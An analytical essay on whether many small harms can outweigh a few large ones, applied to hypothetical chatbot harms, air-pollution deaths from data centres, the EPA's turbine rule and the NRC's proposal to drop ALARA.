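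Another way to resist the conclusion is to put a ceiling on the total badness of trivial harms. If the first headache counts as 1, the next as 1/2, the next as 1/4 and so on, every headache makes things worse but the total never reaches 2. Temkin suggests a scale of this kind, on which two years of torture score 7 and a hangnail never scores more than 1, however long it lasts. Norcross replies that if each stage between the torture and the hangnail is worse than the one before, and the hangnail is worse than the last of them, the hangnail must score more than 7, which contradicts the scale. A ceiling on headaches also implies that the millionth person's headache hardly matters, although it hurts as much as the first.

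The step-by-step argument is strong, but it shows only that *some* number of headaches is enough to outweigh one death. In Norcross's illustration, one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion mild headaches. On those figures, a chatbot that gave each of a billion users one mild headache might still do less harm than one that killed a single person.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, asked whether it would be worse to torture one person for 50 years or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of 3^^^3 people. He chose a number so large that its exact size could not matter: 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high. Anyone who gives each speck the same badness, however tiny, and adds them up has to conclude that the specks are worse. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, still defends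 that answer. *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* describes an objection from Paul Gowder, who pointed out that the case for adding up harms relies on intuition too. The thought experiment is also a poor guide to how bad a billion specks would be, because nobody can imagine a number as large as 3^^^3.

#### Speed limits and coal mines

Norcross also argues that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Norcross considers several differences between allowing faster traffic and killing someone to prevent headaches, and finds none of them morally sufficient. One is that the victims of faster traffic are unknown. Another is that many of them chose to travel by road and benefited from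 the higher speeds, but children have no say in how they travel, and pollution from faster cars kills people who may never go near a road. A third is that the government lets people die instead of killing them, but Norcross argues that leaving a baby to drown in order to prevent headaches seems just as wrong as killing someone for that purpose. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) makes a similar argument about coal miners, some of whom die so that other people can have heating and electricity.

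These examples are weaker than they look, because someone who judges risks beforehand can accept most of them without adding up different people's harms. Most drivers gain more from higher speeds than they lose from a slightly higher risk. Miners receive wages for their risk, and heating does more than prevent discomfort. Deaths from pollution are the best evidence for Norcross's view, since the victims may get little or nothing in return.

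Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses small risks more directly to argue that one death is less bad than five million people each having a moderate headache for 24 hours. He reasons that one death is less bad than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would cause five deaths on average. Running that risk is in turn less bad than having the headache, as people show when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. Someone who judges by results can accept that each person would prefer the risk but still deny that about five deaths are less bad than five million headaches. The argument therefore depends on the same choice between judging risks beforehand and judging them by their outcomes.

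### Counting only claims that are close enough

Many people think that enough serious harms can outweigh a larger one, but that trivial harms cannot. Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one young adult's life, but that preventing day-long mild headaches never could. About 31% thought that neither could, and only 4% thought that both could. Voorhoeve says that the sample does not represent the public, and probably not even philosophers.

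Limited aggregation is an attempt to justify the majority's answer. Voorhoeve (2014) calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker ignores irrelevant claims, adds up the rest according to their strength and chooses the option with the largest total. As Mann (2026) explains, a claim to avoid a mild headache is so much weaker than a claim to avoid early death that no number of headaches can outweigh one early death.

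Voorhoeve decides which claims are close enough by asking whether a person could permissibly put their own claim before a stranger's. A person may spend their own money on preventing their own paraplegia instead of on saving a stranger's life, but may not do the same to prevent a headache. By this test, one user's loss of a minute is irrelevant when weighed against another user's serious injury. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would be harder to classify, and the answer would presumably depend on how much it damaged the person's life.

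Voorhoeve can accept each step in Norcross's chain because neighbouring harms are close enough to compare. He rejects the conclusion because, on his view, headaches don't count when a death is at stake. Critics such as John Halstead call this ad hoc, since defenders seem to have adjusted the rule to give the answers they wanted. Voorhoeve replies that moral principles and judgements about cases normally support each other, and that his rule has an independent basis in what people are morally permitted to do for themselves.

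#### When another option changes the choice

A more serious difficulty arises when there are more than two options. In Voorhoeve's example, preventing 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweighs saving one life, and saving a billion people from losing a finger outweighs preventing the paraplegia. A lost finger is serious enough to weigh against paraplegia but not against death. If the choice is only between the fingers and the paraplegia, the rescuer should save the fingers. If the rescuer could also save the one life, the fingers no longer count, and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia. Adding the option of saving a life changes what the rescuer should do, even though the rescuer does not take that option.

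Voorhoeve answers with an example. You may keep your spare room empty, because taking in an asylum seeker would be generous but is not a duty. Then a friend you had promised to put up asks to stay. You may not break the promise just for your own comfort, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker. Once the friend asks, you may no longer keep the room empty, even if you never let him stay. This shows that an option nobody chooses can affect which other options are permissible. It is less clear that the example fits the rescue, because the person about to die gains nothing when the rescuer helps the paraplegics instead of the people losing fingers.

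Tomlin, in *On Limited Aggregation*, argues that limited aggregation also breaks basic rules of consistency. Suppose that saving a billion fingers outweighs preventing 1,000 cases of paraplegia, and that the first option is then changed so that it also saves one life. If the rescuer compares every claim with the strongest claim on either side, the life makes the fingers irrelevant, and the 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh the life alone, so saving an extra person has made the option worse. Voorhoeve avoids this by comparing each claim only with claims on the opposing side. But then, if the second option also saves a few fingers, those fingers do not count because they compete with a life, while identical fingers on the other side do count.

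Mann's *The relevance view* defends the view against Tomlin. Liao and Lim's *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (2024) changes the view by drawing a fixed line of severity, so that whether a claim counts as serious does not depend on what it competes with. This restores consistency, but it requires rejecting one step in Norcross's chain and so accepting that, for some pair of very similar harms, no number of the lesser can outweigh one of the greater.

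Limited aggregation can also give bad results over a series of decisions. Suppose a developer can add many safety notices like the earlier one, each preventing 50 serious injuries a year and taking a minute a year from each of a billion users. A minute is too small a loss to count against a serious injury, so the developer should add the first notice. The same reasoning supports each further notice. After 1,000 notices, each user spends almost 17 hours a year reading them, and each user's yearly risk of serious injury has fallen by 1 in 20,000. Many users might reasonably refuse this exchange. Judging all the notices together would not necessarily help, because 17 hours may still be too small a loss to count.

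### The units assessors add in

Assessors seldom discuss whether many headaches can outweigh a death, because their choice of unit usually settles the question. In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, by cost-effectiveness. They ranked capping teeth above treating terminal appendicitis, which caused public outrage. Voorhoeve sees the outrage as support for limited aggregation. The philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes it simply to compassion for people the policy would let die. Both explanations fit, so the case is stronger evidence against the ranking than for any particular theory.

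#### Years of healthy life

Public health agencies often use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs):

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with a condition × its disability weight

Disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm from hundreds of conditions worldwide, gave a tension headache a weight of 0.037 in its 2013 edition. A death that costs someone 50 years of life therefore counts as much as about 490,000 day-long headaches. The study gave mild depression a weight of 0.145, so a product that made a million people mildly depressed for a year would cause 145,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), as many as 2,900 such deaths.

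The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) implies that enough headaches outweigh a death, and it can be used to calculate how many. But it counts only losses of health, so it gives no weight to a wasted minute, or to loneliness unless it leads to illness.

#### Money

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from what people pay to reduce small risks or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Economists using this method value the risks beforehand, from each person's point of view, and then add up the payments.

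*Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024) gives an example meant to show what is wrong with letting many small harms outweigh a few large ones. A policy removes a 1-in-100 risk from 1,000 people and costs 100 million others $1 each. Finkel and Johnson say that traditional cost-benefit analysis would reject it. If the risk is of death, the policy prevents 10 deaths for $10 million each, so the result depends on the value assigned to a statistical life. At the US Department of Transportation's 2023 figure of $13.2 million, the policy narrowly passes, but it would fail if everyone had to pay $2. Finkel and Johnson would give intolerable risks "paramount, not infinite, weight". Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, supports such a priority because serious injuries prevent people from pursuing almost any goal in life, whereas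 many gains in welfare matter much less.

Losses of a single dollar are still worth counting because money, unlike headaches, can be pooled. A government might save more than 10 lives by spending $100 million on vaccines or safer roads.

#### Time

Minutes are harder to pool than dollars, and transport planners have long disputed whether a million savings of one minute are worth as much as 16,667 savings of an hour. Critics of valuing them equally say people can't do anything useful with one minute. In 1977 the association of American state highway officials advised planners to value each minute much less when the saving on a journey was under five minutes. A British study in the 1990s, by the consultancies Accent and Hague Consulting Group, found that drivers not travelling for work seemed to attach little or no value to such small savings.

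The US Department of Transportation nevertheless chose the same hourly value for small and large time savings in its 1997 guidance, and Britain's transport ministry also uses a constant value. One reason is that planners could otherwise change a road project's value by dividing it up. Ten improvements that each save one minute would together be worth less than one that saves ten minutes, even though drivers would arrive at the same time. Companies could similarly split products to stay below a cut-off.

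The constant value can also be right when people need time in larger blocks. Suppose a bus leaves every ten minutes and passengers reach the stop at random times. If they all arrive one minute earlier, nine out of ten still catch the same bus and gain nothing. The tenth catches the previous bus and saves ten minutes, so the average saving is one minute, as the constant value implies.

These are good reasons to treat minutes alike when comparing one road with another. They do not show that saved minutes can make up for deaths, but transport agencies also use the values to weigh one against the other. If an hour is worth $20 and preventing a death is worth $13.2 million, saving about 40 million minutes is worth as much as preventing one death.

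The table shows the results of applying different methods to the chatbot that wastes 52 minutes a year for each of a billion users, again assuming that an hour is worth $20 and a death takes away 50 years of life.

| Method | What the lost time amounts to |
|---|---|
| Treat lost time as lost life | About 2,000 deaths |
| Convert time and deaths into money | About 1,300 deaths |
| Count DALYs | Nothing, because nobody's health suffers |
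| Limited aggregation, with a life at stake | Nothing, because the claims are irrelevant |
| Limited aggregation, with only other people's time at stake | 99,000 person-years, if the individual losses are of similar size |

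## A no-threshold count of AI harm: air pollution from data centres

Researchers have already done the whole calculation for one diffuse harm from AI, from exposure to a cost in dollars. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many of the power stations that supply it burn coal or gas. Their exhaust adds very slightly to the pollution that hundreds of millions of people breathe. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first posted as *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates how many Americans fall ill or die as a result.

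Most of the harm comes from fine particles, or PM2.5, which are at most 2.5 micrometres across. Some are small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Power stations emit some of these particles directly. Others form in the air over several hours from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, often far downwind.

### From electricity to deaths

American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total. Han and colleagues divided the grid into 14 regions, estimated what share of each region's electricity went to data centres, and attributed the same share of the pollution from the region's power stations to them. They also counted pollution from the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts and often run for 10 to 20 hours a year for maintenance.

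To trace where the pollution goes, they used COBRA, a simplified model from the EPA that estimates how much each source adds to the particles and ozone in every county. COBRA then applies a response model. For deaths from fine particles, it has the form

extra deaths = usual deaths × (1 − e^(−*β*Δ*C*))

where Δ*C* is the rise in concentration, in micrograms per cubic metre of air, and *β* is 0.00639 for the low estimate and 0.01133 for the high one. For very small rises, this curve is practically a straight line. An extra microgram raises the death rate by about 0.6% or 1.1%. In a county where 10,000 people die each year, a hundredth of a microgram would therefore add roughly one death a year.

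Finally, COBRA puts a price on each outcome, using the value of a statistical life for deaths.

| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Health cost | $6.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Health cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |

The 433 deaths equal a yearly risk of about 1.3 in a million for each American. An average rise of less than 0.02 micrograms would be enough to cause them, while the legal standard for the annual average is 9 micrograms. The $47 is mostly the dollar value COBRA assigns to that slight extra risk of death, and nobody is billed for it.

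Han and colleagues stress that these are modelled estimates, not observed deaths. They call the national burden modest, at about 1.3% of the health cost of all fuel burned in American power stations, factories and buildings. But in the worst-affected county, the cost per household is about seven times the national average.

The count also covers much more than AI. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, uses an estimate that AI accounts for about 15% of the energy data centres consume. At that share, AI would be responsible for about 65 of the 433 deaths.

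### Which steps are measured

Electricity use is one of the more certain steps, but it is still partly an estimate. Muller had data on about 2,800 data centres but had to assume that they ran at 55% of capacity. COBRA's figures for power-station emissions are projections that reflect regulations as of May 2018. Han and colleagues assumed that diesel generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. Records showed about 7% in Virginia and between 3% and 12% at some data centres in Quincy, Washington. The researchers also applied Virginia's emissions per unit of electricity to the whole country. The estimates of how the pollution disperses and how many deaths it causes come entirely from models.

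The table shows how far some of these assumptions move the 2023 total of $6.7 billion.

| Assumption changed | Total health cost |
|---|---|
| Generators emit 3% to 12% of what permits allow | $6.3 billion to $6.8 billion |
| Generators emit everything permits allow | $11.3 billion |
| Low or high response estimate | $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion |

Generators would emit as much as their permits allow only in an extreme case, such as very long nationwide power cuts. Within the recorded range, generator emissions affect the total far less than the choice of response model does. For 2028, data centre growth matters about as much as the response model, since the high-growth total is 1.8 times the low-growth total.

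Newer estimates are also very sensitive to the response model. Muller puts the damage from data centres' electricity in 2025 at $24.6 billion, which is far more than Han and colleagues' figure but includes $20 billion from greenhouse gases. Air pollution accounts for the other $4.6 billion, or about $18 per megawatt-hour. The equivalent for the power stations in Han and colleagues' estimate is $35, and would be $26 if they had used only their low response estimate. Muller used emissions data for 2025 where they existed and counted only deaths from particles, which may explain some of the remaining gap. A steeper response function adds $6.1 billion to Muller's total, more than doubling the damage from air pollution.

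Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, measured part of the chain directly by studying the gas turbines in Mississippi, near the Tennessee border, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. Satellites showed that nitrogen dioxide over the surrounding area rose by about half as the company added turbines. About 116,000 people live where the increase was largest, and the nearest recently active official monitor is 25 km away.

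Satellites measured the gas, but Qiang and colleagues had to model the deaths. They estimated that particles formed from the turbines' nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 deaths a year. Using a response function from a more recent study of American adults nearly doubled the estimate, to 8.5. Changing the model of how pollution spreads made much less difference. When both models released the exhaust at ground level, one gave 5.4 deaths and the other 6.0.

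Han and colleagues left private turbines like these out of the national count because they were still uncommon. But according to Qiang and colleagues, the gas-fired capacity under development to directly power American data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. In Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Michael Cork estimates the toll of one Virginia data centre with its own turbines at 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year. Cork co-founded a consultancy that sells such analyses. He says it can be surprisingly hard to find out how much pollution a plant emits, because there is often no full record of how often it runs.

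### How to read the total

The blogger Andy Masley accepts that data centres can cause serious local pollution but thinks readers of Han and colleagues' paper easily overestimate the national harm. In *A crash course on US air pollution*, he objects to the paper's comparison of training a large AI model with more than 10,000 return car journeys from Los Angeles to New York. Modern cars emit so few particles that, by his estimate, 10,000 such journeys produce about as much PM2.5 as heating ten American homes with wood for a winter.

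Masley also objects that COBRA assigns the same value to a death at 89 as to a death at 30. The average person killed by fine particles dies three or four years early, and most are over 70. On that basis, the 433 deaths amount to about 1,500 lost years of life, or a little over two minutes a year for each American. This is an average, and the whole loss falls on a few hundred people who each lose years. Counting years of life instead of deaths also changes how risks compare. By Masley's account, air pollution kills more Americans than car crashes do but takes away fewer years of healthy life. In 2003 the EPA tried giving a lower value to the lives of people over 70, and it dropped the idea after critics called it a "senior death discount".

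### Why the evidence is better than for radiation

The COBRA estimate includes deaths in places where the air meets the legal standard. Many of these deaths would drop out of the count if the threshold for harm were at that standard, so the count depends on evidence about the effects of pollution below that level.

Such evidence is much easier to collect for particles than for radiation. If one town's air contains 5 micrograms more than another's, its death rate from all causes is about 3% to 6% higher, by COBRA's coefficients. A radiation dose of 10 mSv raises cancer deaths by only about 0.3%. The number of deaths a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a study of the two towns would need less than a hundredth as many deaths as a study of that radiation dose. Researchers can therefore look for harm at the levels people breathe, instead of extrapolating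 as radiation researchers do from bomb survivors.

Studies of air pollution and mortality can cover very large groups. Thurston, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Ambient Particulate Matter Air Pollution Exposure and Mortality*, examined 517,041 Americans. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *The association between long-term exposure to low-level PM2.5 and mortality*, used 242,320 deaths in Queensland, Australia, to study low concentrations in particular. They compared changes over time between places, which removes the effect of lasting differences, such as one postcode always being poorer than another, but not of differences that change along with the pollution. *Implementing the US air quality standard for PM2.5 worldwide* reports that several earlier studies found harm at very low concentrations.

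Data centres also add particles to air that already contains several micrograms of them per cubic metre. A threshold would make the extra particles harmless only if it were above the existing level. The same applies to radiation, which adds to a natural background, but that background is too low for studies to show clearly whether it does harm.

#### Four million deaths or nine

Despite good evidence of harm in ordinary air, models differ on the level of pollution below which they assume no risk. One version of the model used in the Global Burden of Disease study had a threshold of about 7.3 micrograms per cubic metre. *Impact of Anthropogenic Emission Estimates on Air Quality and Human Health Effects* explains that the Global Exposure Mortality Model, which Burnett and colleagues published in 2018, assumes no risk below 2.4 micrograms. If a data centre added a hundredth of a microgram to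 a county's existing 7, it would cause deaths under the newer model but no harm under the older one.

The choice of model can also more than double the estimated global death toll, even though scientists have studied this harm in millions of people. Burnett and colleagues estimated that outdoor particles caused 8.9 million deaths in 2015, compared with about 4 million under the model the Global Burden of Disease study was then using. *Air quality and health co-benefits of China’s carbon dioxide emissions peaking* reports that Burnett and colleagues relied on 41 studies of outdoor air in 16 countries, including one study in China. The other model had used studies of tobacco smoke and household fires to fill gaps at high concentrations. Burnett and colleagues also counted deaths from more diseases.

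### The EPA stops pricing the benefit

In January 2026 the EPA set new emission limits for gas turbines, such as those that power Colossus 2. In the accompanying analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still report the pollution in tons.

The agency argues that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". Its usual shortcut was to multiply the tons of pollution by an average harm per ton, although the real harm depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live downwind. It adds that as the air gets cleaner, the effects of the remaining low concentrations become harder to estimate precisely. A spokesperson told Axios that not monetising a health impact "DOES NOT equal not considering" it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).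 The agency says it will resume monetising health impacts once updated models are rigorous enough.

Critics reply that the agency has abandoned sound methods. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the EPA had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades, and objects that its analysis now includes only costs to industry.

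The EPA is right that the uncertainty is large. When the agency proposed a stricter version of the turbine rule, its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) had no turbine-specific figures for harm per ton, so it used figures from other industries. It gave two separate estimates of the health benefits.

| 2025 to 2032, in millions of dollars | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
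|---|---|---|
| Health benefits | 195 | 674 |
| Cost of compliance | −166 | −166 |
| Harmful side effects, such as ammonia emissions | −88 | −169 |
| Net benefit | −59 | 340 |

The uncertainty was large enough to change the conclusion about whether the rule did more good than harm. Readers could see this because the agency had published both results, which answers the complaint about false precision better than publishing no result would have.

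The EPA is also considering whether to separate harm above the legal standard from harm below it. If it then counted only the harm above the standard, that cut-off would remove almost the whole total. A study that Masley cites estimated that 99% of American deaths from fine particles in 2017 happened at exposures below the standard of the time, 12 micrograms. This estimate comes from a response model, so it is not evidence that there is no threshold.

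### What happens when an uncertain number is left out

Leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit analysis counts it as zero, so without the health benefits, the 2024 analysis would have shown a certain loss instead of a possible gain of $340 million.

The final rule was much weaker than the proposal. It requires only one category of turbine to use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust with ammonia and a catalyst. It also loosens the limit for some large, efficient turbines. According to the EPA, the rule saves industry between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. The EPA's yearly figures for the same period add up to between 765 fewer tons of nitrogen oxides and 220 more. The EPA put a dollar value only on the savings, so the rule appears beneficial in dollar terms whether emissions rise or fall. This does not prove that leaving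 out the benefits of lower emissions made the rule weaker.

The missing number matters more legally for some rules than for others. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* notes that setting air quality rules does not require a cost-benefit analysis. But for equipment such as turbines, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider the cost of reducing pollution.

The EPA removed benefits from the sum because they were uncertain, but it kept a cost estimate that was also uncertain. It lacked data on the cost of better combustion controls for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of SCR instead and acknowledged that the result was probably too high.

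An assessor who distrusts an estimate can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting SCR to new turbines like those at Colossus 2 would prevent damage worth 1.49 to 1.62 times its cost over 30 years, so the equipment is worthwhile unless they have overstated the damage by about half or more. Even if an assessor gives this estimate a 70% chance of being right and otherwise expects no harm, the expected benefit is 1.04 to 1.13 times the cost.

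## From a total to a decision

How accurate a total has to be depends on the decision it's used for. Qiang and colleagues could recommend pollution controls for gas turbines without knowing the exact damage, because they only had to know whether the damage exceeded the cost of the controls.

### Four uses of a total

A rough number is often good enough for ranking products, as long as the same errors affect each estimate. Suppose an assessor uses the same response model for two chatbots and estimates that one injures 900 people a year and the other 300. If the model overstates the risk threefold for both, the true numbers are 300 and 100, and the first chatbot is still worse. The ranking could be wrong if the first chatbot has mostly light users and the second mostly heavy ones, because a threshold below which use does no harm would then reduce the first total more than the second.

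Choosing a safeguard requires comparing what it prevents with what it costs. A correction that costs $10 million a year and halves a harm worth between $100 million and $1 billion is worthwhile anywhere in that range. If the harm is worth between $5 million and $50 million, the uncertainty is still tenfold, but the correction may or may not be worthwhile.

A regulator can set a limit on exposure without knowing the total harm, but it needs to know the risk per unit of exposure. Suppose it limits hours of use so that nobody's added risk exceeds 1 in 100,000. If the true risk per hour is ten times the estimate, a user at the limit faces an added risk of 1 in 10,000. The regulator can allow for such errors by setting a stricter limit, though users would lose some hours of use.

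Assigning blame is the most demanding use of a total. Someone who sues usually has to show that the product probably caused the injury, and statistics alone can show this only if the product at least doubles the risk. The chatbot that adds 100 injuries to a million falls far short of that, so statistics alone can't show that it caused any particular injury. A government could still charge the company a fixed amount per expected injury without identifying the victims, but a threefold error in the total would make the charge wrong by the same factor.

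### The order to reconsider ALARA

Radiation regulators use a rule that requires judgement rather than a total. In 1959 the ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", wording that later became "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). American radiation safety has included the principle since 1971. Under ALARA, a power station whose workers receive 10 mSv a year, well below the American limit of 50 mSv, must still look for reasonable ways to reduce the dose.

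In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, to reconsider LNT and ALARA. The order aims to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. According to the science news service AIP, it states that the two models "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, such as protecting people against radiation below natural levels. That example is weak, because if risk is proportional to dose, an added millisievert does the same harm whatever the natural background is.

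The order also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits. In the strictest version, a licensee would only have to show that doses were below the limit, and would need few other precautions. Such a limit makes sense for damage such as skin burns, which occurs only above a known threshold. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer, so it rejected this approach and kept the linear model.

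The agency nevertheless proposed to remove ALARA from its rules. It argued that licensees had often applied the principle "without a reasonable stopping point", adopting any available way to reduce doses because they feared enforcement. As evidence, it said that licensees differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that they generally spend far more than the value the agency's guidance assigns to avoiding it. In 2021, when the NRC refused the petitions to abandon LNT, it explained that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description correct but now says that licensees' practice has departed from it.

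Its replacement is a "graded approach", in which specified doses trigger specified duties. The table combines existing rules with guidance the agency plans to issue.

| Expected yearly dose | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | Train the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 5 mSv | Monitor that worker's dose |
| Worker, above 50 mSv | Use a special procedure for exceeding the yearly limit |
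| Member of the public, below 0.25 mSv | No analysis of further reductions |
| Member of the public, 0.25 to 1 mSv | Compare the cost of further reductions with their benefit |

The proposal would keep the basic dose limits but allow more exceptions. A worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv. Licensees could apply for higher limits for the public. They would have to consider reducing radioactive emissions once the most exposed person's dose reached 0.25 mSv a year, up from 0.1 mSv.

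The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a campaign group, calculated that 3 in 100 workers would get cancer from five years under the new worker rule. That is the total risk from those five years, not the increase caused by the change. The existing limit of 50 mSv a year already allows 250 mSv in five years, and under LNT the risk depends only on the total dose. The change would add cancers only if it led workers to accumulate larger total doses.

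### A price per person-rem as a stopping rule

American regulators measure dose in rem, and 1 rem is 10 mSv. The NRC values avoiding one person-rem of collective dose at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, or $520,000 per person-sievert. It gets this price by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer per rem:

price per person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk of death per rem

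With the risk of 5.7% per sievert used earlier for Chernobyl, the price implies a value of about $9.1 million per death avoided.

Suppose new shielding costs $40,000 and saves each of 20 workers half a rem. The shielding would avoid 10 person-rem at $4,000 each, so it would be worthwhile. If it saved each worker only a fifth of a rem, the cost would be $10,000 per person-rem, and the licensee could refuse to install it. The price gives ALARA the stopping point the agency says it lacked.

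A fixed price relies on LNT more heavily than ALARA does. Someone who thinks small doses probably carry some risk can support ALARA without knowing how large that risk is. But a single price for every person-rem makes sense only if each one does the same harm, whether it is spread across 20 people or 20,000.

The planned guidance for the public combines this price with a cut-off that can contradict it. If a facility gave 10 million people 0.2 mSv a year each, the collective dose would be 2,000 person-sieverts a year, and avoiding it would be worth about $1 billion a year at the agency's price. Yet the licensee would not have to analyse reductions, because each dose is below the 0.25 mSv cut-off. This case is extreme for a nuclear plant, where few people receive doses close to that of the most exposed person, but small exposures to very many people are normal for an AI product with a billion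 users.

At a public meeting in August 2026, someone suggested that the new treatment of emissions resembled the abandoned policy on radiation "below regulatory concern". Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that David Garmon, a member of the agency's technical staff, categorically denied this, because licensees would still have to monitor and record emissions down to zero. That difference is real, but the new level of 0.25 mSv is higher than the old policy's 0.1 mSv, and the old policy also had a separate criterion for collective dose.

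### Objections to the proposal

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, accuses the agency of accepting the science but dropping the protection based on it. In UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the rule would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". He also says the agency reaffirmed that no level of radiation is safe. That goes further than the agency's proposal, which says that no threshold has been established but that the margin of error at low doses includes zero effect.

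Keeping LNT does not require keeping ALARA. LNT implies that every reduction in dose has some benefit, but whether that benefit justifies the cost is a further judgement, which can be expressed as a price. LNT does rule out treating an increase in exposure as harmless.

Former staff of the Environmental Protection Agency make this stronger objection in Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). They point out that the NRC's draft analysis lists increased exposure of workers and the public under "benefits", with health effects "of unknown magnitude" that the NRC expects to be minimal. The analysis does not estimate the added dose, although the NRC has a response model and a price for valuing it.

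By the agency's own figures, a small increase in exposure would cancel out the rule's savings. The agency expects the rule to save industry, states and itself a total of about $10.5 million a year. At $520,000 per person-sievert, an extra collective dose of about 20 person-sieverts a year would offset that, and would cause a little over one death a year under LNT. The Environmental Protection Network counts more than 17,000 licences, so the average increase needed is about 1.2 person-millisieverts a year per licence. An assessor could judge whether the increase was likely to be larger than that without a precise forecast.

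The agency's best reply is that its savings figure omits the main benefit. It argues that overcautious use of ALARA may do more harm to society than the radiation does, by hindering nuclear energy. If the agency's rule led to more nuclear power and less coal burning, it could prevent deaths from air pollution. But the Environmental Protection Network objects that the agency gives no example of a reactor that ALARA prevented or delayed. It also suggests keeping ALARA and issuing guidance with explicit stopping criteria. The agency rejects merely clarifying ALARA because it doubts that would solve the problem permanently.

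The dispute over emissions has a similar gap. The agency calculates that 70 years at 0.1 mSv a year adds about 0.04 percentage points to a person's 20% lifetime risk of dying of cancer, and that 70 years at 0.25 mSv a year adds about 0.09. The Environmental Protection Network replies that the 20% is irrelevant because regulators should ask how much risk a business may add. It also notes that older studies found no facility above 0.1 mSv. If emissions will stay that low, the change brings little benefit, but if they are going to rise, the agency should estimate the harm.

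Eleven State Attorneys General (2026) asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. In their joint comments, they argue that the higher emissions level undermines the Environmental Protection Agency's 1996 decision to leave these emissions to the NRC. That decision depended partly on the expectation that doses would not exceed 0.1 mSv. The attorneys general also call the 45-day comment period inadequate for a proposal that drew more than 1,750 comments.

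Radiation safety specialists are more divided. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) quotes Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University, who approves of ALARA but agrees that people have consistently misinterpreted it. Bahadori doubts that the savings will last, since workers who expect higher doses may demand higher pay. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favours the graded approach but would start monitoring individual workers at 1 mSv instead of 5. Martinez objects to letting workers exceed the yearly limit without considering their lifetime dose, and suspects that some of the changes replace one kind of subjectivity with another.

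Others want the agency to go further. In its *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026), the America First Policy Institute also asks for a further review of LNT.

The rule is not yet final. The executive order set an 18-month deadline, and in March 2026 officials still expected to finish by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the planned date had moved to 17 February 2027, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance timetable (2026). The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, as McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

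### When protection does the harm

Avoiding a dose of radiation can do more harm than the dose would. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, more than 150,000 people left their homes. Authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to indirect effects of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and the strain of living in shelters. Most of the dead were elderly. The national government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker with lung cancer.

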